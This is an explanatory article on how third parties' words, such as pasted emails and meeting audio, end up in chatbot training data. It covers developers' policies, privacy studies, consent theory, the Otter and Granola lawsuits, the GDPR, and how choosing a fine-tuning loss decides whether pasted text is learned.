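# Third parties' words in user conversations and what AI models learn from them

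## How other people's words get into chatbot training data

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text how to continue or answer whatever a person types. Much of that text comes from the public internet. Some comes from earlier conversations with the chatbots' users, who often paste or upload material by or about other people.

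A woman emails a colleague to say that she will miss Thursday's deadline because her son is having surgery, and that their manager has already turned down her request for leave. The colleague pastes the email into a chatbot and asks for a kind reply. He is the user, because he has the account and has accepted the terms of service. The company that trains and runs the chatbot is the developer. The woman is a bystander, someone other than the user whose words or details are in the conversation and whose consent nobody asked for. Her son and the manager are also bystanders, although they wrote none of the email. If the developer keeps the exchange and later trains a model on it, all three are in the training data.

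### The ways in

Pasting is the simplest route, but there are others. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, reviewed 58 studies of assistants that their makers designed around one user and that end up involving more people. Some of those people use the assistant too. Others never touch it, and they enter either through material the user holds about them or through a microphone or camera near them. Together with what developers list as data they collect, this gives roughly six routes:

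- The user pastes a message that somebody sent, as in the email case.
- The user uploads a file. One spreadsheet of customers or folder of job applications can bring in hundreds of people at once.
- The user shares a screenshot, or the assistant takes one. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, its software reads the text in images that people add to a prompt, and when Gemini operates an Android app for someone it captures whatever the app has on screen.
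- The user records a meeting or leaves a voice assistant running. AI notetakers, some of whose makers now face lawsuits over consent, capture everyone in the meeting, and wearable assistants can pick up people who are merely nearby.
- The user connects a mailbox, calendar or photo library, and the assistant fetches what it needs. The user may not even have read the email in question. Google gives the example of a request to summarize an email from a named contact, for which it processes "personal data about others".
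- The assistant writes something about a bystander into its memory, the notes it keeps about a user and brings back in later conversations.

Memory is the least visible of these because the user usually does nothing to cause it. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from ChatGPT histories donated by 80 users. ChatGPT created 96% of the entries without a detectable request to remember something. The researchers used GPT-4o to label the entries, and it identified personal data, as defined by European law, in 28% of them. Names were among the most common kinds. The study did not record whose names they were, and many must have been the users' own. An entry about a user's co-worker whose son needed surgery would be consistent with these findings, but nobody has counted such entries.

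Of the 123 roles Chen and colleagues recorded for additional people, 23 belonged to people who did not use the assistant, 15 through sensing and 8 through information the user held. These counts reflect what researchers have studied. Pasting an email takes seconds and needs no special hardware, so it probably happens far more often than its small share of the literature suggests.

### Where a conversation can enter training

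Developers train a chatbot in stages, and a stored conversation could serve in any of them.

In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next word in an enormous body of text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned". Early guesses are close to random, but they improve over millions of sentences as the training program slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. A developer can add chat logs to this text, and the model then trains to predict the sentences in the woman's email like any others.

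Supervised fine-tuning comes later and uses much less text. The developer collects prompts with good example replies and trains the model to imitate the replies. The pasted email is part of the prompt, and the example reply can come from a person who improves on what the chatbot wrote. Google does something similar. Its human reviewers judge whether Gemini's replies were poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones, which Google uses to help its models respond better. A reviewer who got the email case could read the whole email. Before review, Google disconnects each chat from the user's account. This protects the user but does little for the woman, because names typed into a chat presumably stay in the text, as the anoni.net community infers in *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026).

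Preference optimization trains the model to produce replies that people, or a scoring model that stands in for them, rate higher. It uses comparisons and ratings, such as clicks on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a reply. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, clicking either button allows the company to train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. With Gemini's training setting off, feedback on a single reply sends Google the last 24 hours of chats, including any uploads and data from connected apps in them.

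In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers often do preference optimization this way, using a model to score the attempts. The score can also come from an automatic test, such as whether code runs. Real conversations are a natural source of tasks. A request like "write a kind reply to this email" can be used as one, and the task then includes the bystander's email.

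These differences matter to the woman because the model practises producing her sentences only if the developer counts her words when it computes the model's error. Otherwise, the model only takes them as input for a reply. Outsiders mostly cannot tell which stage her email would reach. OpenAI lists its users as one of three sources of training information, alongside the public internet and partner organizations. It describes both pretraining and post-training (a common name for the later stages), but does not say which sources it uses at which stage.

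### What developers say they do with chats

The most thorough comparison of developers' promises is *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, by King, Klyman and colleagues (2025). The Stanford team collected 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025, and coded them by hand against principles drawn mainly from California's consumer privacy law. They concluded that all six companies appear to train on users' chats by default. The finding is less certain for Amazon, because its written policies did not address the matter and the researchers relied on a notice inside its chatbot, Nova.

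Until 2025, Anthropic had been the exception, training on consumers' chats only if they had explicitly opted in. In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), published on August 28, Anthropic asked existing users to choose a setting by October 8 and presented the change as giving them a choice. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, described it more bluntly as a move from opt-in to opt-out for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes in online terms. Anthropic now keeps chats for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days otherwise. The new terms cover new and resumed chats, so they apply to an old conversation once the user reopens it, including anything the user pasted there.

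The defaults were still in place in the second half of 2026. In September, *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) listed ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI as products that collect conversations to improve their responses. Paying for a personal plan does not change this. OpenAI turns data sharing on by default for its Free, Plus and Pro plans (*What if I want to keep my history on*), though users can switch it off and keep their chat history. The anoni.net community checked Google's help pages on November 8, 2026, and also found no distinction between paid and free users. It found no way to keep a chat history while opting out of training, because one setting controls both. That setting is on by default for adults with personal accounts.

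For a bystander, the differences that count are in what each company includes:

- Training at Anthropic can draw on the entire conversation and on data from its browser extension. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training*, it leaves out raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user copies that content into the chat.
- Google does use data from connected apps to improve its services. It leaves out audio from spoken conversations with Gemini by default, but it uses the transcripts, and to a person worried about what she said, the transcript is most of what matters.
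- Microsoft, at the time of the Stanford study, excluded the contents of uploaded files. It was also the only one of the six to describe removing specific details from chats before training, among them names, phone numbers and email addresses.

Anthropic's rule keeps the raw text of an email out of training if Claude fetches it from a connected mailbox, but the same text is eligible if the user pastes it into the conversation.

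A user who switches training off stops Anthropic from using their stored chats in future training runs, but Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy setting* says the data stays in models already trained and in training that has already started. Even after a user opts out, Anthropic may train its internal safety models on conversations its classifiers flag. Google keeps human-reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes their activity.

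Business accounts have different training rules. By default, OpenAI does not train on what customers enter through ChatGPT Business, Enterprise or Edu, or through its API, the interface that other companies' software uses to reach its models. Anthropic's 2025 change also excluded its work, government and education products and its API. Google needs the customer's permission to train on data from the Google Workspace editions covered by its business privacy terms. King and colleagues call the result a two-tiered system, in which paying organizations get by default the privacy that consumers must seek out. Bystanders don't choose which tier their words fall under. If the woman's employer pays for a business plan but her colleague pastes her email into his personal account, consumer terms apply to it, and she has no way of knowing.

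Developers also leave much unexplained besides the question of stages. Google describes the chats that reviewers read as a "subset" but gives no proportion. OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce the amount of personal information in its training datasets, and Anthropic says it uses tools that filter or obfuscate sensitive data, but neither description includes an error rate or a list of what is removed. King and colleagues also cite reporters' interviews with contract workers who reviewed chats for Meta and routinely saw identifying information. The reporters identified at least one person from chat data the workers shared. California's law classes the contents of emails and text messages as sensitive personal information, the same category as health data. Yet companies address other people's data mostly by advising users, as when Google asks them to get permission before recording people.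 People can ask Anthropic for a copy of their personal data or for its deletion, but a bystander would first have to know that the chat exists, and Anthropic warns in *How do you use personal data in model training* that these rights are limited and that acting on them in a training dataset is complex.

### How much bystander text there is

No public study has measured how often other people's words get into chatbot training data. The closest is *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024), which examines what people disclose to chatbots. It uses WildChat, a public collection of about one million conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models. The conversations came from people who agreed to share their chats in return for free access.

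The researchers sampled 5,000 English conversations, one per internet address so that a few heavy users would not dominate. GPT-4 sorted the conversations into tasks, such as translation or editing code. A commercial Microsoft service then searched them for personally identifiable information (PII), such as a name, an email address or an account number. Over 70% of queries contained PII. The rate was 48% in translation requests and 16% in code editing, two tasks where one might not expect any PII.

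The 70% is not the share of conversations that expose a real person. Most of the detections are names of people and organizations, many of the names come from stories and role-play, and the detector sometimes mistook fragments of code for web addresses. The count also misses some personal details because WildChat's creators had already run one round of PII removal. A passage can also be revealing without containing any PII. Almost 15% of queries touched on a sensitive subject, such as sexual preferences or drug use, that PII detection does not cover. The researchers also suspect that people may bring more sensitive or disallowed requests to a free research chatbot than they would elsewhere.

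These figures do not separate users from bystanders, although bystanders clearly appear in the data. People who asked for help with a message often included private texts and emails verbatim, especially about work and money. One example, with the names changed, is a business email reporting the price a named contact had agreed to. Another is a professor's draft recommendation letter that includes a student's marks.

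The study has no count of such cases, although one of the sensitive topics that GPT-4 labelled was "quoted emails and messages". The researchers checked 20 positive labels for each topic by hand and discarded any topic with accuracy under 70%, and quoted messages was the only topic that failed. That category was the obvious place to start counting, though it would have missed some bystanders and included some of the users' own emails.

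Newer studies have better data but still don't separate users' personal information from other people's. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) obtained complete ChatGPT histories from donors in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, containing 1.24 million user messages. An open-weight model, Llama-3.3-70B, flagged 34.5% of the messages as containing personal information. This figure can't be compared with the earlier 70% because the unit, definition and population all differ. Jobs and education account for a quarter of the flagged messages. Family life and relationships, the category most likely to involve other people, accounts for about 4%, or 17,000 messages. But Zaman and Garimella looked for what users reveal about themselves, and a colleague's medical news in a pasted email could fall under several of their twenty categories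 or none. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), which also draws on donated histories, reports personal data in 51% of conversations about health but doesn't specify whose data it is.

Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* that a model usually receives a message as one block of text, with nothing to show where pasted text ends and the user's typing resumes. WildChat doesn't label pasted text either. They asked 20 models to edit a pasted passage that had an unrelated remark by the user on the line below. Depending on the model, the remark ended up inside the edited passage in 7.7% to 66.7% of cases. Explicit markers around the pasted passage reduced the error significantly in 19 of the 20 models. The experiment tested editing on passages from public datasets, so it shows that models can confuse a user's words with pasted text when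 the boundary is unmarked, but not what happens in training.

In September 2026 Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, began marking longer pastes in one of its chat boxes so that the model can tell them from typed text. If developers stored marks like these with their conversation data, they could measure how much of it users had pasted. They would still have to work out who wrote the pasted text, because people also paste their own drafts.

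## Whether a user can consent for someone else

The colleague who pasted the woman's email had accepted the chatbot's terms and left its training setting on. Any permission to train a model on her words came from him.

Consent is permission that makes it acceptable to do something that would otherwise wrong the person who gives it. It counts only if the person gives it freely and knows roughly what they are agreeing to. Sometimes one person can give it for another. A parent can agree to a child's operation, and an adult who might fall into a coma can name somebody to make medical decisions for them. The law or the patient has authorised the stand-in, who must decide in the patient's interest. Nobody authorised the colleague to decide about the woman's email, and he pasted it to get help with a reply.

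### Privacy that depends on other people

Researchers call her situation interdependent privacy, because her privacy depends on what other people choose to share. *Interdependent Privacy: Let Me Share Your Data* (Biczók and Chia, 2013) gave an early account of it under that name. A common example at the time was a Facebook app that collected details about a user's friends once the user had installed it, even if those friends had chosen careful privacy settings.

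Liu, Acs and Biczók (2025), in *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes*, describe the problem in economic terms, as a burden that one person's decision to share places on others. The colleague gets a kind reply in ten seconds while the woman carries the risk, so he has little reason to hold back even if he wishes her well. Liu, Acs and Biczók also read the privacy policies of 20 brands of video doorbells and cameras. Some of the makers acknowledged that their devices record visitors and passers-by, but used disclaimers to leave the device's owner responsible. Google's advice to get permission before recording people also leaves the responsibility with the user.

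Some users interviewed for *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023) gave ChatGPT tasks that involved other people's data, such as answering a colleague's email, and worried about it. But the usual privacy tools are designed for people managing their own data. A chatbot's settings page has a switch for the user's chats but none for the other people in them. Models may not make up for this gap. *IDP-Bench* (2026) tests how well they understand situations where one person shares another's data.

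### One email, two uses

Interdependence explains who can be harmed by sharing, but plenty of sharing that affects other people is harmless or even kind. Many privacy researchers use the theory of contextual integrity to tell which sharing is acceptable. Nissenbaum, who developed the theory, defines privacy in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019) as the appropriate flow of personal information. Information can be shared without violating privacy if the sharing follows the norms of the setting the information came from. For example, tenants expect a landlord to ask about their finances, but people would be angry if a good friend told others the details of their troubled marriage.

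Nissenbaum describes any such norm with five parameters: whom the information is about (the subject), who passes it on (the sender), who gets it (the recipient), what type of information it is, and on what condition it passes (the transmission principle), such as "in confidence" or "because the law requires it". All five must be specified before anyone can judge a flow, and changing one can be enough to break a norm. Her example is a video camera in a public place. People in a street can see who is looking at them but not who is behind a camera, so the camera changes the transmission principle even though, as its defenders point out, any passer-by could see the same people.

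Suppose the woman also emails a friend about her son's diagnosis and what the surgeon told her. The friend doesn't know some of the medical terms, so she forwards the email to a chatbot and asks what they mean. The developer later trains a model on the chat.

| Parameter | The email to the friend | The email in training |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The son, and also his mother | The same two people |
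| Sender | The mother | The friend, who passed it to the developer |
| Recipient | One friend, whom the mother chose | The developer, perhaps its human reviewers, and the model's users if the model can reproduce any of it |
| Information type | A child's diagnosis, told as family news | The same diagnosis, as sample text |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, so that the friend can understand and help | Under terms the friend accepted, so that the developer can improve its product |

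Only the subjects are the same in both columns. The table leaves out a step between them, when the chatbot explains the medical terms. That step adds a company to the recipients, but it still serves the purpose for which the mother wrote, and she might well be glad of it. Contextual integrity distinguishes the explanation from the training, while under a theory that treats privacy as secrecy, both would be the same leak.

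A changed flow of information can be acceptable. Nissenbaum holds that social settings exist to serve certain purposes and values, and that her theory can give grounds for accepting a new practice as well as for rejecting it. A developer could argue that medicine aims to help the sick, and that models which explain diagnoses better will help many families. This matters, but it would matter more if training such a model required this particular boy's diagnosis.

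Nissenbaum contrasts her theory with the "notice and choice" approach behind most online privacy settings, under which a company respects people's privacy if it tells them what it does and lets them refuse. She thinks this standard is too weak. Training on bystanders' words does not meet even this standard, because the mother got no notice and no chance to refuse.

### The argument that the user's agreement is enough

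A developer can still make a reasonable case that it needs nobody's permission except the user's:

1. The user lawfully holds the message.
2. A person who lawfully holds a message may use a tool on it.
3. The developer, in running the tool, acts for the user.
4. So the user's agreement covers what the developer does with the message, including training.

The claim about lawful holding is usually true. The woman sent her colleague the email, and it is his to read and keep. Holding something lawfully doesn't permit every use of it, as with a doctor's patient files, but this limits only what follows from the claim. For recordings, the claim itself can be false. UC Today, a trade publication, cites the attorney Joseph Lazzarotti, who calls a host's permission on everyone else's behalf the "single-consent" model and considers it legally precarious in states such as California and Illinois, where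 all parties have to agree.

It is also hard to object to a user putting someone else's message through a tool. People run their mail through spam filters, spell-checkers and translation services, and senders neither expect nor want to be asked each time. A chatbot does send the text to a company that may store it for years, but web mail does too. An objection to storage alone would therefore apply to most email.

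The claim that the developer acts for the user is true while the chatbot drafts a reply, but not when the developer trains a model on the chat. Then the developer is working for itself and its future customers, and the user gets only a tiny share of the benefit. Similarly, if a translator hired to translate a letter keeps a copy and prints it in a textbook she sells, she is no longer working for her client. The client's permission settles only the client's own complaints, so the person who wrote the letter can still object.

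One defense of training is that people retell each other's words all the time. A patient tells a therapist about his mother, and the therapist gets better at her job by hearing about hundreds of mothers, none of whom agreed to it. The analogy is strong because the therapist's gain also outlasts the session and benefits other clients. But it works only if a trained model resembles the therapist, who keeps general lessons and has a duty to keep the rest confidential. It would fail for a model that could recite the mother's emails, so it depends on how much specific text models retain, which researchers can measure.

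Another reply is that the harm is tiny, because one email among billions of records will probably never surface, and the colleague could do the woman more damage by gossiping at lunch. This may well be right for a typical record. The argument is weaker for unusual records, such as one that pairs a rare name with a rare disease, and an average over billions of records hides those cases. There is also an old philosophical objection to judging how wrong an act is by how much harm it does. If someone reads a stranger's diary and puts it back exactly where it was, he does no visible harm, but most people would still say he shouldn't have read it.

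The last reply is that asking is impractical. Nobody could ask every customer in an uploaded spreadsheet, and the developer often can't tell which words in a chat belong to someone else. But the developer can answer the user and still leave the chat out of training. The difficulty of asking is therefore a poor reason to train on the chat, though it is a good reason to let the user get help without asking. The difficulty also largely disappears in meetings, where everyone is present and software could ask them on screen.

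The user's agreement seems to cover only the help the user asked for. Training on a bystander's words might still be defensible because the risk is low or the public benefit is large, but not because the user agreed to it.

### Otter and the account holder's consent

American courts have started to consider a similar argument in cases about speech. Otter.ai sells a notetaker that joins video meetings as a visible participant and transcribes them. In February 2025, Justin Brewer, a Californian with no Otter account, attended a Zoom meeting in which another participant used the notetaker. He sued the company on August 15, 2025, alleging in *Brewer v. Otter.ai* that it recorded him without his consent and used his words to train its speech recognition and other models.

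Much of the complaint concerns whose permission the notetaker seeks. Brewer alleges that it asks the host if the host has no Otter account, and never asks anyone else. If the host has an account linked to the meeting software, the notetaker may join without asking anyone. Otter can notify participants before the meeting, but according to Brewer this setting is off by default. He points to a competitor, Read.ai, which lets anyone in the meeting stop the recording.

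Brewer also quotes Otter's privacy policy. In it, Otter says it trains on "de-identified" audio and on transcriptions that "may contain Personal Information", and asks account holders to make sure they have the necessary permissions from co-workers, friends and others. He objects that Otter has never explained how it de-identifies the audio. Removing names from a recording would still leave people's voices and whatever they said about themselves.

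The court combined his suit with three others as *In re Otter.AI Privacy Litigation*. As ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026) describes the combined complaint, the plaintiffs allege that the notetaker also takes screenshots and creates voiceprints, measurements of a voice that can identify the same speaker in later meetings. Their claims fall into four groups:

- wiretapping and eavesdropping, under federal and Californian law
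- unauthorised access to the participants' computers
- collection of voiceprints, under an Illinois law on biometric data
- invasion of privacy, unfair competition and related wrongs under Californian law

Otter's defence resembled the argument in the last section. According to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026), Otter said it merely provides a service at the direction of the account holder or host, and so can't be a third party intercepting the conversation. A participant can't eavesdrop on a conversation they are part of, and if Otter is only the host's tool, it is legally much like a tape recorder on the host's desk. Otter also argued that the plaintiffs had suffered no real injury. In an April 2026 brief, which MLex's *Otter.ai files reply in support of dismissing US privacy claims* (2026) quotes, it said they had not plausibly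 alleged that they "disclosed private or sensitive information".

At a hearing on August 3, 2026, Judge Eumi K. Lee said she was "not persuaded" that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the legal right to bring the case (Miller, 2026, *Otter.ai faces skeptical US judge in bid to dismiss privacy litigation*). Ten days later, she allowed the wiretapping, eavesdropping and voiceprint claims to go ahead. She found that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Otter kept and used their conversations for its own commercial purposes, including developing models, so they could argue that it was a third-party eavesdropper.

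Lee's ruling on injury is relevant to the reply about tiny harms. The plaintiffs had not shown that any model repeated their words to anyone. But according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026), Lee found it enough at this stage for them to allege that they were injured when private conversations were recorded, transcribed and retained without their consent.

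Otter won on other points. Lee dismissed the computer-access claims because the plaintiffs had not alleged the kind of loss those laws require. Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026) adds that several plaintiffs had not shown a reasonable expectation of privacy. The most detailed account of this part is *Your AI Notetaker Just Became A Liability* by O'Connell, a consultant to wealth managers. He writes that the invasion-of-privacy claims survived only for a plaintiff who described a call with a medical provider, and that calling a conversation "sensitive" was too vague. Nissenbaum's theory would suggest something similar, since nobody can tell whether a flow of information was appropriate without knowing what kind of information it was and who shared it with whom. The plaintiffs may amend most of the dismissed claims.

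Federal law presents the plaintiffs with a harder problem, because the federal wiretap law lets one party to a conversation consent to its interception for everybody. The plaintiffs rely on an exception for interceptions that further a crime or a tort (a civil wrong), as the law firm MoFo explains. They allege that Otter wronged them by taking their conversations and using them to train its systems for profit. Lee found this theory plausible, according to O'Connell.

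O'Connell goes further and overstates the order by treating it as a holding that a notetaker company can be liable as an eavesdropper. At this stage, judges take the plaintiffs' allegations as true and decide only whether they would amount to a violation. Otter has not lost the case, and nobody has yet proved what it did with Brewer's words. But the surviving claims could be expensive. O'Connell puts damages at $5,000 per violation under the California law and $10,000 or more under the federal one, and according to Brewer's complaint, Otter has over 25 million users.

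Lee's ruling depended on what Otter allegedly did with the data, but other judges in California have required less. In *Ambriz v. Google*, a 2025 case about Google's AI for customer-service calls, the callers had not alleged that Google trained on their calls. The judge let the case continue because Google had the "capability" to use them, as Goodwin (2025) reports. Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025) describes another judge taking the same approach to ConverseNow, whose software answers the phone for restaurants. The rival "extension" approach treats a company as an extension of its customer unless it uses the data for itself. Under the capability approach, a promise not to train on the data might not protect an AI company that is still able to do so.

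This doesn't apply neatly to the pasted email, because wiretap laws cover intercepting a communication in transit, and the woman's email had arrived before her colleague opened the chatbot. Dinzeo (2026), in *AI changes the conversation around California’s wiretap law*, sees both clues and complications in the Otter ruling for similar claims against ChatGPT and Grok. The reasoning about whose purpose the company serves would also apply to a pasted email, but a bystander would need to bring the claim under a different law.

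### Granola and the notetaker nobody sees

People in a meeting with Otter can see a notetaker in the list of participants, but Granola's software takes the audio directly from its user's microphone and speakers, and nothing appears on anyone else's screen. The company's website advertised this: "Other people in the room won't know it's there." A Florida woman alleges in *Chamberlain v. Granola*, filed in the same federal district on July 30, 2026, that another participant's copy of the software transcribed her this way. *The Wave Continues to Build* (Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis, 2026) calls her theory novel because she sues on behalf of people who never used the product or agreed to its terms.

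According to Barnes & Thornburg's *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026), Granola says it doesn't save audio. It can notify other participants through a chat message and a video watermark, but both are off by default, and the company leaves customers to work out what notice the law requires. On its free and business plans, Granola uses anonymised meeting data to improve its models unless the user opts out. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) points out that the other participants can't opt out. Granola also acknowledges that nobody can extract data from a model after training.

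Barnes & Thornburg doubted that the federal wiretap claim would survive, because the region's appeals court requires a criminal or tortious purpose beyond the interception, and the plaintiff complains mostly about the interception. The firm published this on August 12, the day before the Otter ruling, and thought a loss for Otter would be a very bad sign for Granola. Lee's view that the tortious-purpose theory was plausible presumably helps the plaintiff, since training happens after a meeting and is separate from transcribing it. In October 2026, Bleicher and Landis were still discussing the case from the complaint alone.

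In *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, a woman who phoned a Chipotle restaurant heard that the call "will be recorded". She alleges that this notice didn't disclose that an AI company would answer the call, take her card details and keep the conversation to improve its models. If a court agrees, consent to a recording would not amount to consent to training. In *Thele v. Google*, people objected to Gemini's access to their email, chats and video meetings. A judge dismissed their complaint in July 2026 because they had not identified any personal information that Gemini reached, and they have since amended it. Bystanders will often have the same difficulty because they rarely know what a company holds about them.

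Third parties have one advantage over users. A judge dismissed a case about voiceprints on Meta's messaging platforms because the plaintiff had agreed to Meta's use of his data when he opened his account, according to Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'*. A company can't make that argument against Brewer, who never signed up.

### European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, defines consent as a sign of the wishes of the "data subject", the person the data is about. A user therefore can't consent for someone else, unless the user is a parent consenting for their young child. A developer that wants to train on the woman's email needs a different legal ground.

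The usual alternative to consent is "legitimate interests". The GDPR lets an organisation process personal data on this basis if it has a legitimate interest in doing so, needs the data for that purpose, and its interest is not outweighed by the interests and rights of the people concerned. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, applied this test to AI models in its Opinion 28/2024. The Board said that developing a model can be a legitimate interest, but that training on personal data is not necessary if the developer could reach the same goal with less of it. When regulators weigh the developer's interest against people's interests and rights, they should consider what those people could reasonably expect, based on factors such as whether the data was public, how the people are connected to the developer and where the developer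 got the data.

The woman's case looks strong on those factors. Her email was private, she has no connection with the developer, and the developer got the text from somebody else. But the board accepts that safeguards can shift the balance in the developer's favor, such as masking personal details or offering people an easy way to object. It leaves the decision in each case to national regulators.

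Information about her son's surgery is health data, which the GDPR gives extra protection. To process it, the developer needs a legitimate interest and also one of a short list of exceptions, such as the person's explicit consent. Opinion 28/2024 does not analyze this issue, although any large collection of chats will contain health data about people who never used the chatbot. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments that would ease the rules on legitimate interests and leftover sensitive data for AI development.

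The law is much more lenient with the user. The GDPR does not apply to individuals' purely personal or household activities. That exemption probably covers the friend who wanted to understand a diagnosis, but probably not a colleague answering email at work. The law isn't always as lenient with device owners either. Liu and colleagues describe a 2021 British case in which a court sided with a woman whose neighbour's Ring cameras picked up images and sound from her property.

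The household exemption does not extend to companies that supply the means of processing the data. They can instead argue that they only process data on a customer's behalf. Liu and colleagues report that Ring calls the device's owner the "controller", the party that decides why and how to process the data, and itself only a "processor". A chatbot developer would struggle to argue this about training, because the developer itself chose that purpose. European law and the Otter ruling draw much the same line between work a company does for its customer and work it does for itself.

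The GDPR also has a rule for personal data that a company gets from someone other than the person it describes. Within a month at most, the company has to tell the person described who the company is, what kinds of data it has, where it got the data, what it will use the data for and what rights the person has. Under a literal reading of this rule, the developer would have to notify the woman, her son and the manager. But the law makes an exception where notifying people is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, provided that the company protects them in other ways, including by publishing the information the notice would have contained.

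A privacy policy for non-users can serve as that public notice, and Anthropic has a separate one. European law gives non-users the right to access, correct and delete data about them, and to object when the company relies on legitimate interests. But to use these rights, the woman would have to find out which chatbot her colleague used and help the company find the text in a chat stored under his account.

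## How a bystander's words can change a model's weights

Suppose the woman never finds out about the chat, and the developer trains a model on it. Her email can change the weights in quite different ways, depending on which of three roles it plays. It can be a target, text the model learns to predict. It can be context, which the model takes as input while it learns to give a certain reply. Or it can be part of an exchange in which the reply gets a score, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

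### Two ways to measure the model's error

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The lower the probability it gave to the token that came next, the higher its loss. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

Developers choose which tokens count. *Stranger, Fan, or Peer?* (2026), a study of chatbots that play characters, compares the two main options. The all-token loss is

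$$L_{\text{all}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{|X|} \log p_\theta(x_j \mid x_{<j})$$

and the reply-only loss is

$$L_{\text{reply}} = -\sum_{j \in R} \log p_\theta(x_j \mid x_{<j})$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $X$ is the whole training example, with the pasted email, the user's request and the reply in order, and $|X|$ is the number of tokens in it.
- $x_j$ is the token at position $j$, and $x_{<j}$ is everything before it.
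- $p_\theta(x_j \mid x_{<j})$ is the probability the model gives to that token after everything before it. The $\theta$ stands for the model's weights.
- $\log$ is the natural logarithm. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the minus sign turns it into a loss. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6.
- $\sum$ means a sum. The all-token loss adds up every position from 1 to $|X|$, and the reply-only loss adds up only the positions in $R$, which are those of the reply.

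Under both losses, the email is part of $x_{<j}$ when the model predicts the reply. But the reply-only loss doesn't count the model's errors in predicting the email itself.

Suppose the woman's email is 500 tokens long. Her colleague pastes it with a 20-token request for a summary, and the chatbot answers in 80 tokens. The example has 600 tokens, and her words are 500 of them:

| Loss | Her email | His request | The summary |
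|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 83% | 3% | 13% |
| All tokens, with email and request at one-fifth weight | 54% | 2% | 43% |
| Reply only | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The middle row follows *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025), which proposes multiplying the loss on the prompt (here, the email and the request) by one weight and the loss on the reply by another. Weights of 1 and 1 give the all-token loss, and weights of 0 and 1 give the reply-only loss. At one-fifth weight, the email still makes up more than half of what the model trains to predict, because it is so much longer than the summary.

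The zero in the last row is correct only if the summary repeats none of the woman's own words. If 30 of its 80 tokens repeat what she said, then 38% of the targets are hers.

These percentages also aren't shares of what the model learns, because some tokens affect training more than others. A model can already predict most of a sentence like "I'm sorry, but I won't be able to make the deadline", so those tokens produce little loss. Her son's name and the date of the operation produce a large loss because the model can't predict them. Under the all-token loss, the details that identify her are therefore among those that training pushes the model most strongly to learn.

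### Which loss developers use

Pretraining uses the all-token loss, so the woman's email would be a target there.

Supervised fine-tuning usually computes the loss only on the model's replies. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reasons: the model should learn to answer users, not predict their questions, and training on prompts can make it memorize them. A project can use different losses at different stages. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) limited the loss to the chatbot's replies in fine-tuning but not in an earlier stage.

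Training on prompts sometimes improves a model, so the convention has exceptions. Chatterjee and colleagues fine-tuned five small models on three datasets with 35 combinations of loss weights. The reply-only loss never gave the best average score, and in 43 of 75 comparisons the best setting gave the prompt some weight. These results probably overstate the benefit, since the best of 35 settings will often beat any particular one by luck. But *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025) also reports slightly better scores with the prompt included, 39.4 against 38.7, so the team kept the prompt in the loss.

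According to Chatterjee and colleagues, earlier work found that the all-token loss helps mainly when there are few training examples or when prompts are long and replies are short. A pasted email with a brief summary is an example of a long prompt with a short reply. So developers may benefit most from training on prompts when those prompts contain the most bystander text.

One line of code can determine whether a model trains on what users type or paste. TRL is a popular open-source library for fine-tuning. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, it trains only on the completion by default if each example is stored as a prompt and a completion, but if the examples are stored as conversations, the developer has to turn on a setting to train on the chatbot's messages alone. A small company that fine-tunes a model on its support chats could miss that setting and train on emails its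 customers pasted.

Some developers publish which parts of a conversation they train on. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) specifies that one version of the model was trained on every chatbot turn and the other on only the last, with everything else left out of the loss. Frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish which losses they apply to conversation data. OpenAI once let customers who fine-tuned its models set how much the prompt counted in the loss, but it had removed the option by the time Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024) wrote *Instruction Fine-Tuning*. The option does not show how OpenAI trains its own models.

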